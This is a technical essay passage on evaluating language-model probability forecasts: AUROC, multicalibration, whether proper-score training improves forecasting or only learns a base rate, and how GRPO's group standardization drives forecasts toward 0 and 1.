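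The example has 500 yeses and 500 noes, which make 250,000 yes–no pairs. The accurate forecaster puts 166,400 of them in the right order and ties on 61,200, so its AUROC is 0.788. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. The forecaster with the swapped numbers gets 0.212.

The shifted and exaggerating forecasters also have an AUROC of 0.788, because a strictly increasing recalibration preserves the order of every pair of forecasts and keeps every tie. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves from the formula that such a recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged, and adds that a map that merges values can change AUROC by creating ties.

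Suppose the accurate forecaster rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1, with 0.5 going up. Its 0.5 and 0.8 become the same forecast. This turns 32,000 correctly ordered pairs and 8,000 wrongly ordered ones into ties, and AUROC falls to 0.740. Resolution falls from 0.072 to 0.060. No recalibration can recover the loss, because nothing in the forecasts now separates the two groups. The exaggerating forecaster is better off, since its 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 are still three different numbers. (Merging raises AUROC if the values were in the wrong order to begin with.)

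AUROC can therefore show whether a poorly calibrated model would be worth recalibrating. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found ECEs between 0.16 and 0.27 for the stated confidence of four language models. Isotonic regression cut these to between 0.005 and 0.032, which is almost perfect calibration. But the corrected confidence was still not much more informative than a constant, because the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the study's other measure of confidence.

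AUROC is a poor substitute for a proper score because it doesn't change when probabilities are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied five rescalings to one set of probabilities, including one that squeezed them all into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. AUROC was identical for all five, while a logarithmic score varied by 5.7. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC for this invariance, because models often misjudge the scale when they state their confidence. That is reasonable for choosing between two measures of confidence, but a person who acts on a stated "90%" needs the scale to be right.

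AUROC and resolution also depend on the questions. Without the 400 questions that have a true chance of 0.8, the accurate forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.66 and its resolution to 0.02, although its answers to the other questions are the same. A fair comparison of two checkpoints therefore uses the same questions for both. When a model rates its own answers, using the same questions still doesn't make the comparison quite fair, because training changes which answers are right.

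### Calibration within groups

A forecaster can have some resolution, look calibrated at every stated probability, and still be miscalibrated in opposite directions on two subjects. Suppose it answers 500 questions about politics and 500 about sport, stating 0.3 for half the questions on each subject and 0.7 for the other half.

| Stated probability | Politics: share that happened | Sport: share that happened | Both |
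|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The forecaster's probabilities are far too close to 0.5 on politics and uninformative on sport. Yet the combined diagram lies on the diagonal, and the mean gap is zero even within each subject. The Brier score is 0.21. Stating 0.1 and 0.9 on politics and 0.5 on sport would lower the score to 0.17. Murphy's decomposition of the whole set shows the fault only as low resolution (0.04 where 0.08 was possible). Recalibration based on the stated number alone can't help, because 0.7 needs to go up for politics and down for sport.

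Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated the chance that answers by the model Qwen3-8B were right, and corrected the estimates topic by topic. Among answers on computer security with estimates between 70% and 80%, the mean estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, even though the mean estimates for the two groups were nearly equal. The published percentages imply that the groups had only 34 and 53 answers, and Fedorova and colleagues picked the case as an illustration. Their broader result, which is firmer, is that correcting for features of the reasoning as well as for topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

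Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement that rules out such cases. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a set tolerance, on every group in the collection. The groups may overlap, so a question about Brazil's central bank can count under both economics and Latin America. They were concerned with fairness. A bank that gives every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated on that community, but it is unfair to members who are more likely than average to repay. The constant forecaster does the same with questions, and it fails the stronger requirement if the collection includes the questions with a true chance of 0.2 as a separate group.

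No finite test set can check calibration in every group, because each question belongs to countless groups and most of them have one member or none in the data. And if any set of questions may count as a group, then the forecasts of 0.7 that came true form a group in which every forecast should have been 1, so only a perfect predictor would be calibrated in every group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond by requiring calibration only on groups that are large enough and identifiable from the available data without knowing the outcomes. In their example, an algorithm predicts a year ahead that each of ten winter days has an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days got a worse forecast than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have identified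 those days in advance, so they don't count as a group. With this restriction, the number of examples their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a thousand groups require about three times as many examples as ten.

Small groups are still hard to check. If an evaluator splits 1,000 questions into 20 groups of 50, there is about a 60% chance that a calibrated forecaster's mean gap will exceed two standard errors in at least one group. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces that chance to about 5%, but then even the accurate forecaster's typical group would need a gap of 0.18 to reach the threshold.

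The reply also leaves open which groups to choose, and the computer security case shows that topics may not be enough. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) find the groups from the data. Their method uses one part of the data to learn where a model is overconfident or underconfident, then measures calibration in those regions on another part. They tested twelve base models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the smoothed calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test set, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. In some other combinations, the model was overconfident almost everywhere, which an ordinary diagram would show. The study doesn't cover chat models, so we don't know from it how common such regions are in those models' stated probabilities.

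### What to report together

An evaluator can tell the four forecasters apart with the mean gap, the share of extreme reports and their error rate, the reliability diagram with its counts, and one proper score. The mean gap identifies the shifted forecaster, the error rate on extreme reports identifies the exaggerating one, and the proper score separates the accurate forecaster from the constant one.

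Different faults can produce the same score, so the score alone can't identify the fault. The shifted forecaster scores 0.188, and so would a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.062. The diagram shows which of them needs recalibration and which needs better information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible, meaning close to 0 or 1, while keeping them calibrated. If forecasters were ranked on sharpness alone, the exaggerating forecaster would come first.

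*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) comes close to this kind of reporting. For the system Jev 1.13, it reports an ECE of 0.020, a Brier score of 0.082, an AUROC of 0.905, and 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more. To judge that 0.7% error rate, readers would also need the average confidence of those answers. The paper also reports the ECE for separate scenarios, with a median of 0.039 and a worst value of 0.077. These look worse than the overall figure, but a scenario could have as few as 30 answers. If a calibrated model gave 30 answers, all with a stated confidence of 0.9, its expected ECE would be about 0.044 by chance, so results for groups should be reported with their sample sizes.

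## Whether a better score means better forecasting or a learned base rate

A model can get a lower Brier score after training without becoming better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, though developers often take a lower score to mean that it forecasts better. Most questions written from news articles resolve no. They tend to ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026. If the untrained model gives such events too much probability, it can improve its score by lowering every forecast, even if it learns nothing about the individual events. That improvement may not carry over to questions from a source where yes is more common.

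Suppose half of 1,000 questions have a 0.1 chance of resolving yes and the other half have a 0.4 chance, so the base rate is 25%. The untrained model distinguishes the two halves but states probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, each 0.10 too high. Training run A removes this overestimate. Run B leaves it unchanged but teaches the model to divide the first half into questions with chances of 0 and 0.2, and the second half into questions with chances of 0.3 and 0.5.

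| Model | States | Brier score | Mean gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.175 | +0.10 | 0.70 |
| After run A | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.70 |
| After run B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.165 | +0.10 | 0.77 |

Both runs lower the Brier score by 0.010, but only run B improves the model's ability to tell questions apart. The gain in run A is the square of the mean gap. If *g* is the mean gap and we subtract a constant *c* from every forecast, the score becomes

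$$\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-c-y_i)^2 = \text{Brier} - 2cg + c^2,$$

which is lowest at *c* = *g*, where the improvement is *g*².

### Five rewards for one model

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of this kind. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions from news events and tested it on 965 others. The base rate was 27.0% in training and 28.5% in the test, so a model that learned the training rate would have nearly the right rate for the test. Training took 200 steps of 32 questions each, less than one pass through the data.

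They ran the training once with each of five rewards and kept everything else the same. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5. All five are strictly proper, and none of the runs used group standardization, which can distort a proper score. The table shows the results for five sampled forecasts per question, with a constant forecast for comparison.

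| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Log reward | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier reward | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical reward | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) reward | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) reward | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

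A model that had learned only the base rate would score 0.204 with an AUROC of 0.5. The untrained model already scores 9% better than that, and the models trained with the log and Brier rewards score 19% better, so none of them has learned only the base rate. Training also raised AUROC, which can't be done by lowering every forecast by the same amount. But the increase was only 0.016 with the log reward and 0.026 with the Brier reward.

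The mean forecast before and after training would show how much of the improvement could come from a general lowering of the forecasts, but Turtel and colleagues don't include it in their tables. Their histograms show only that the trained models give low probabilities much more often. However, the mean forecast can't differ from the base rate by more than the ECE. For the untrained model that difference is at most 0.11, so its mean forecast lies between 0.175 and 0.395.

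Subtracting a gap of 0.1099 from every forecast would improve the Brier score by 0.1099², or 0.0121. Training improved it by 0.0208 with the log reward and 0.0213 with the Brier reward. A uniform subtraction can therefore account for at most 58% of the gain, or slightly more if we raise any negative forecasts to zero.

The ECE also gives a minimum improvement for a more flexible correction, which subtracts each bin's own gap from the forecasts in that bin. This correction improves the score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average absolute gap, again 0.0121. So an evaluator could have improved the untrained model's score on these questions from 0.186 to 0.174 or better without any training. About 0.002 of that improvement would be luck, because the correction is fitted and scored on the same outcomes.

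### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues divide the improvement with the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which Satopää and three co-authors published in 2021. It assumes that each event depends on a hidden quantity *Z*\*, normally distributed with mean *μ*\* and variance 1, and happens if *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster sees only an imperfect signal *Z* of this quantity:

$$Z \sim N(\mu^*+\mu,\ \gamma+\delta), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Z,Z^*)=\gamma, \qquad p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

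where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias *μ* moves all forecasts in one direction. The information *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the signal's variation relates to the outcome, and the noise *δ* is the variation that does not. The forecaster in this model is unaware of its bias and noise, so it is calibrated only if both are zero.

The next table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement, in percentage points of the untrained model's Brier score as estimated by the BIN model. A negative value means the component got worse.

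| Reward | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

Bias makes the largest contribution with every reward. It accounts for 61% of the total with the log reward and 58% with the Brier reward. This fits the limit calculated from the ECE, since 6.06% of 0.186 is 0.0113, the improvement from removing a uniform gap of 0.106. A simple correction could produce much the same improvement, because bias in the BIN model changes Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) by the same amount for every forecast, which is nearly the same as adding a constant to the log odds.

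The information estimates are harder to interpret, because they depend partly on how widely the forecasts are spread. Doubling every value of Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) for a calibrated forecaster with *γ* = 0.25 doesn't change the order of the forecasts or add information. But the BIN model then fits the forecasts best with *γ* = 0.43 and *δ* = 0.32, so its estimates of both information and noise rise.

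Something similar may explain part of the difference between the log and Brier rewards. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each reward, using different random seeds. On average, the Brier models were 2.46 points better on information and 2.28 points worse on noise than the log models, and the mean AUROC was 0.7395 for both. The extra information therefore didn't improve the ranking of single forecasts, but it may still be real and show up when averaging several forecasts removes noise. In the main runs, the median of five forecasts per question had an AUROC of 0.771 with the Brier reward and 0.752 with the log reward.

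The two rewards with the largest information contributions also produced the longest answers. Answers averaged 1,089 tokens with the Brier reward and 2,692 with Beta(8,8), compared with 363 to 790 with the other three. Longer reasoning may therefore explain the extra information, but five runs are too few to tell.

### Seeds, samples and questions

The three runs with the log reward differ only in their random seed, yet their ECEs are 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 965 questions by chance, so the first two models are hard to distinguish from calibrated ones. The difference between the log and Brier rewards in the main table, 0.043 against 0.057, is well within the variation between seeds, but the drop from 0.110 before training is larger than that variation.

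The Brier scores show the same pattern. All six runs score between 0.1635 and 0.1682, much better than the untrained model's 0.1861. But the Brier reward beats the log reward by 0.0005 in the main table and trails it by 0.0011 in the three-seed averages. The study is therefore good evidence that training improved the score, but weak evidence about which reward is better.

Results also depend on how the evaluator combines repeated forecasts. The main figures count each of the five forecasts per question separately. Taking their median improves the untrained model's Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788, about a third of the gain from training with the log reward. It also raises AUROC to 0.7415, slightly above the log-trained model's 0.7407 for single forecasts. But ECE barely changes, from 0.110 to 0.107, because taking a median reduces random variation but not a bias the five forecasts share.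 When both models use medians, training with the log reward still improves the Brier score by 0.016.

Turtel and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much the choice of questions matters. They draw 965 questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the difference between the trained and untrained models, and do this 2,000 times. For the log reward, the middle 95% of these differences are improvements of 0.012 to 0.030. For Beta(8,8), they are improvements of 0.001 to 0.026.

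Each draw of a question includes all five of its forecasts because they share one outcome. Treating all 4,825 forecasts as independent could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Even the correct interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not for variation between seeds or any dependence between questions.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works. The other two, Satopää and Tetlock, are academics who helped develop the BIN model. Independent replication of both the training result and the decomposition would be valuable.

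### Mantic's run and *Future-as-Label*

In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic described a similar run with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward, again without group standardization. The model received research that other agents had collected, then produced a mixture of probability distributions for when the event might happen. A program used this mixture to calculate the chance that the event would happen before the deadline.

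Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament and reported Metaculus' baseline score, which is 100 × (1 + log<sub>2</sub> *p*) for a probability *p* on the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and putting 100% on the actual outcome scores 100. Training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8. Always stating 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3, which implies that about 22.6% of the test questions resolved yes.

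The untrained model thus already beat a constant forecast by a wide margin, much wider than in the August study. On Mantic's scale, training with the log reward in the August study raised the score from 19.4 to 26.0, while always stating the base rate would score 13.8. The two gains are about the same size.

A gain of seven points could still come from a lower average forecast. A forecaster who always stated 37% on Mantic's test questions would gain about seven points by switching to 22.6%. Mantic reports neither its model's mean forecast nor any calibration figures, so we can't tell how much of the model's gain came from such a shift.

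Two other results in the post seem to point to better forecasting, but a learned base rate could also explain them. Training added only three points when the model lacked the research and the tools for building distributions. The larger gain with them could mean that the model learned to use the research, or that the tools had made the untrained model's probabilities too high, leaving more to correct. The trained model also received 40% of the weight in the best combination of models, and Mantic attributes its value to forecasts that differ from those of other models. But its forecasts could differ because they were generally lower, and lower forecasts could improve a combination whose other members were too high.

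*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from Lightning Rod Labs, reports larger gains from training Qwen3-32B with the log reward on 5,120 generated questions.

| Test set | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

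The untrained model did little better than a forecaster who always states 0.5 and so scores 0.25. Squaring the model's ECE, as before, shows that a bin-by-bin correction would have recovered at least 70% of the gain on the Metaculus questions and 66% on the generated ones, though a small part of that would be luck.

*Future-as-Label* doesn't report the base rate of either test set, so readers can't compare the trained model with a constant forecast of that rate. If 27% or fewer of the generated questions resolved yes, always forecasting their base rate would match or beat the trained model's Brier score of 0.198. The shares of questions that resolved yes in the company's August dataset were close to 27%. The study's only control for the effect of training is the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model. Taking the median helped slightly on the Metaculus questions and made the Brier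 score worse on the generated ones, and it couldn't have removed a bias that all seven forecasts shared.

### Correcting the untrained model

A direct test would correct the untrained model's lean and then check how much of the training gain remained. The simplest correction adds the same constant *a* to the log odds of every forecast:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a.$$

The evaluator chooses the *a* that gives the best log score on the training questions and then applies it to the test questions. At the best value, *p′* − *y* sums to zero over the training questions, so the constant removes the mean gap on them. It doesn't change the order of the forecasts, and it keeps them between 0 and 1, whereas subtracting a constant from the probabilities could move some outside that range.

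The trained model needs the same correction. In the example of runs A and B, the best constant for the untrained model is −0.53, which changes its probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.13 and 0.37 and improves its Brier score from 0.175 to 0.166. Correcting the trained models leaves run A at 0.165 and improves run B from 0.165 to 0.156, so the remaining advantage is 0.001 in run A and 0.009 in run B. If we corrected only the untrained model, the correction would seem to explain nearly all of the gain in both runs.

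The constant must be fitted, because a correction chosen in advance may be wrong for the model, as the fixed multiplier of √3 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* was. Platt scaling, which fits a slope as well as a constant, usually leaves less of the gain than fitting the constant alone.

The evaluator should also compare the corrected Brier score with that of a constant forecast. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and similar methods often reduced calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 while moving most forecasts into a narrow range near the base rate.

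One constant may also be too simple. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate constant for each source of questions, because its model was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from the economic database DBnomics. Training could teach a model such differences, which would raise its AUROC even if it learned nothing about individual events. If half the questions are of a kind that resolves yes 10% of the time and the other half are of a kind that resolves yes 50% of the time, a forecaster who knows only these two rates has an AUROC of 0.74, about the level of the trained models in the August study. Knowing the rate for each kind of question is part of forecasting, but a forecaster could get those rates from a short table.

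### Tests of recalibration against training

None of the three reports on training includes this correction. In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues call for researchers to compare proper-score training with an external calibrator, using the same data, model and computing budget. They warn that training may otherwise get credit for correcting a distortion that a simpler calibrator could fix.

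Dai and colleagues had already come close to doing this in May 2026, although their aim was to test a new calibrator of their own. They put 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to the model trained in *Future-as-Label* and to Qwen3-32B without that training. They applied Platt scaling (to the probabilities instead of the log odds) and isotonic regression, fitting both on earlier questions from the same platforms.

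In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran a closer version of the test outside event forecasting. Their models estimate the probability that an experiment will support a biological hypothesis, given results from related experiments. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Brier reward, once to answer directly and once to reason first. For every model, they then corrected the probabilities by fitting a slope and a constant on the log odds. They fitted this correction on one half of the test cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so no case influenced its own correction.

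The last column shows the advantage of the trained model over the untrained one after both have received the correction.

| Comparison | Untrained | Untrained, corrected | Trained | Trained, corrected | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Platt | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.004 |
| Dai and colleagues, isotonic | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.003 |
| Igoe and colleagues, direct answer | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.040 |
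| Igoe and colleagues, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.009 |

On event questions, isotonic regression alone raised the untrained model's performance to the trained model's level. Correcting both models left between 14% and 19% of the trained model's original advantage. Luck could explain a remainder that small, and Dai and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. Only 17% of the questions resolved yes, so always stating 17% would score 0.141. The untrained model scored worse than that before correction and about the same after Platt scaling.

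Training raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.677, which again suggests a small improvement in distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. But averaging ten forecasts from the untrained model gave an AUROC of 0.700. The comparison also favours the corrections in one respect, because Dai and colleagues fitted them on questions from the test platforms, while the trained model was trained on generated news questions.

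On 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi, the same corrections made the untrained model's forecasts worse. Its Brier score rose from 0.238 to 0.251 with Platt scaling and to 0.244 with isotonic regression. The trained model did worse still, at 0.258, and its AUROC was also lower (0.638 compared with the untrained model's 0.651). We would expect this if training had mainly taught the model to give lower probabilities, which didn't suit Kalshi's questions. But Dai and colleagues don't report Kalshi's base rate, and more than half of these questions were about finance, so the change of subject could also explain the results.

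In the biology study, half of the hypotheses were true and the untrained models stated probabilities that were too low, so training raised their forecasts. Correction removed 72% of the advantage for the model that answered directly and 90% for the one that reasoned first. The rest reflects better ranking, since AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.77 for direct answers and from 0.70 to 0.73 with reasoning. Claude Opus 5, which had no training on this task, scored 0.200 after the same correction, better than the trained model that reasoned first.

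Igoe and colleagues also tested what carries over to a new subject by training a version of the model that outputs a probability directly from its internal state on two of their three areas of biology and testing it on the third. The Brier score improved every time. The model achieved 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability that came from training on all three areas, but at most 10% of the improvement in resolution. On genetic associations, its resolution was lower than before any training, although its Brier score improved from 0.351 to 0.299, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 0.5.

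These corrections don't show whether a model that does its own searches has learned to find better evidence. Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast events, and divide its remaining error into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating the wrong probability given the evidence found. To separate the two, they had versions of the model forecast from evidence that other versions had found, and they report improvements in both. A better reading of the same evidence could still be partly a learned base rate. But if an untrained version forecasts better with the evidence that the trained model found, a base rate learned in training can't be the reason.

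## How reward normalization in training pushes forecasts to the extremes

Standard GRPO takes a rollout's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division, called group standardization, can push forecasts towards 0 and 1 even when the reward is a strictly proper score. Turtel et al. and Mantic both trained their models without this step.

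DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards strengthens the signal from rare successes. If one of 32 rollouts is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.97 before the division and 5.6 after it. The division can't change which rollouts training favors, because the correct answer to a problem is always the same and every rollout in the group has the same divisor. When a model forecasts events, the same evidence can precede a yes on some questions and a no on others, and the standard deviation of the rewards depends on the outcome.

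### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the division in reward normalization on an artificial task whose true probabilities they knew. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, chose a random probability of yes between 0 and 1 for each category, and used those probabilities to draw the answers. In place of a language model, they used a table that gave each category's chance of producing each of 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score.

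They trained this model with standard GRPO and with three methods that don't divide by the spread of the rewards: GRPO with that division removed, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction of it, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other rollouts. The model learned well-calibrated probabilities with all three. Standard GRPO pushed its probability to 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half.

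The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to state the probability, as a percentage from 1 to 99, that using CRISPR to reduce one gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. The effect was strong in half of the cases, and the test used genes that the model had not seen perturbed in training.

| | Standard GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO | PPO |
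|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, artificial task | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ECE, CRISPR task | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, artificial task | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, CRISPR task | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, artificial task | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, CRISPR task | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of one half, barely changes because the division in reward normalization moves forecasts away from one half without moving them across it. The ECEs of about 0.04 on the CRISPR task are close to what a calibrated model would get by chance alone on a test of about 1,400 questions.

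All four methods can also limit how far one batch of rollouts changes the model, and that limit might have caused the bias instead. Bereket and Leskovec therefore repeated the artificial experiment with ten updates per batch and with both loose and very tight limits. The ECE stayed at 0.239 for standard GRPO and never exceeded 0.008 for the other methods.

The CRISPR comparison is less even because it uses the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three methods, but takes standard GRPO's checkpoint from the same step, when its validation reward had already been falling for some time. Standard GRPO's error of 0.292 shows what continued training leads to, and a developer who stopped earlier would probably have measured a smaller error.

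### Which statistics detect the collapse

We can calculate what each statistic would show in the artificial task if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Statistic | Forecaster who states the true rates | After the collapse to 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 0 |
| Share of reports at or beyond 0.05 and 0.95 | 10% | 100% |
| Error rate among those reports | 2.5% | 25% |
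| ECE | 0 | 0.24 |
| Slope on the log odds | 1 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.245 |
| Log score | 0.50 | 1.16 |

Neither the mean gap nor accuracy reveals the collapse. The base-rate ceiling doesn't either, because half of the reports are at 0.99, which is below the maximum of 53% that a calibrated forecaster could put at 0.95 or above. The collapse is clearest in the error rate among extreme reports, which is 25% when the reports imply 1%.

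The ECE of 0.24 follows from the true rates. The categories that end up at 0.99 have true rates from 0.5 to 1, which average 0.75, so the gap is 0.24. The gap is the same for the categories that end up at 0.01, whose rates average 0.25. When a model forecasts only these two values, its ECE is 0.99 minus its accuracy, and the measured accuracy of 0.751 gives the published ECE of 0.239. On the CRISPR task, this formula would give 0.32. The published ECE is lower, at 0.292, so some of the forecasts had probably not reached 0.01 or 0.99.

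AUROC falls because the forecasts no longer separate a category with a rate of 0.55 from one with a rate of 0.95. This loss of resolution accounts for 0.021 of the 0.078 increase in the Brier score, and miscalibration accounts for the rest. The collapsed model's log score is much worse than the 0.69 it would get by always stating 0.5.

The mean gap is zero only because the true rates are symmetric around one half. If every question had a 0.3 chance of yes, all reports would fall to 0.01 and the mean gap would be −0.29. News questions mostly resolve no, so if forecasts on a set of them collapsed to the low extreme, it could at first look as though training had corrected a bias towards yes. Tracking how often questions with low forecasts resolve yes would distinguish the two.

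### How the division changes the target

Suppose a question has a chance *q* of resolving yes, and a rollout that states *p* earns *r*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) if it does and *r*<sub>0</sub>(*p*) if it doesn't. Let *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>1</sub> be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards after a yes, and *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *σ*<sub>0</sub> the same after a no. With the division, the expected advantage of stating *p* is approximately

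$$A(p) = q\,\frac{r_1(p)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{r_0(p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Without *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>0</sub>, this is the expected score minus a constant, which is highest at *p* = *q* for any strictly proper score. The division changes the weights of yes and no from *q* and 1 − *q* to *q*/*σ*<sub>1</sub> and (1 − *q*)/*σ*<sub>0</sub>. The best report is then a different probability, the target *t*, with odds

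$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

Bereket and Leskovec derived these weights and estimated the spreads by simulation. We can go one step further for rollouts that all state probabilities close to some value *c*. Over such a short range, each reward is almost a straight line in *p*, so the spread of the rewards is the spread of the reports times the slope of that line. The slopes are linked because the score is proper. If the true chance were *c*, stating *c* would be best, so the expected reward must be flat there:

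$$c\,r_1'(c) + (1-c)\,r_0'(c) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} \approx \frac{|r_0'(c)|}{|r_1'(c)|} = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The target odds are therefore about the true odds times *c*/(1 − *c*). If the true chance is 0.7 and the rollouts already cluster at 0.7, the target odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4, which is a probability of 0.845. When the reports reach 0.845, the target moves to 0.927, and when they reach 0.927, it moves to 0.967. The result is the same for the log score, the Brier score and any other smooth proper score whose slopes aren't zero.

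This first-order calculation ignores the curvature of the reward and the small constant that most programs add to the standard deviation. In one of Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, the reports were spread more widely around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For that distribution, the exact standard deviations of the log reward give a target of 0.82 instead of 0.845. If the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the log reward has the same standard deviation for both outcomes, so the division causes no distortion until the model begins to settle on an answer.

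The four rollouts from the earlier explanation of training illustrate the effect. They give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and 70% of such questions resolve yes. The reward is the negative Brier score. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.043 if the question resolves yes and 0.099 if it resolves no.

| Report | Average advantage without division | With division, after a yes | With division, after a no | Average advantage with division |
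|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −1.52 | +1.36 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.005 | +1.29 | −1.46 | +0.46 |

With the division, the rollout at 0.8 does best on average by a wide margin, instead of the two at 0.7.

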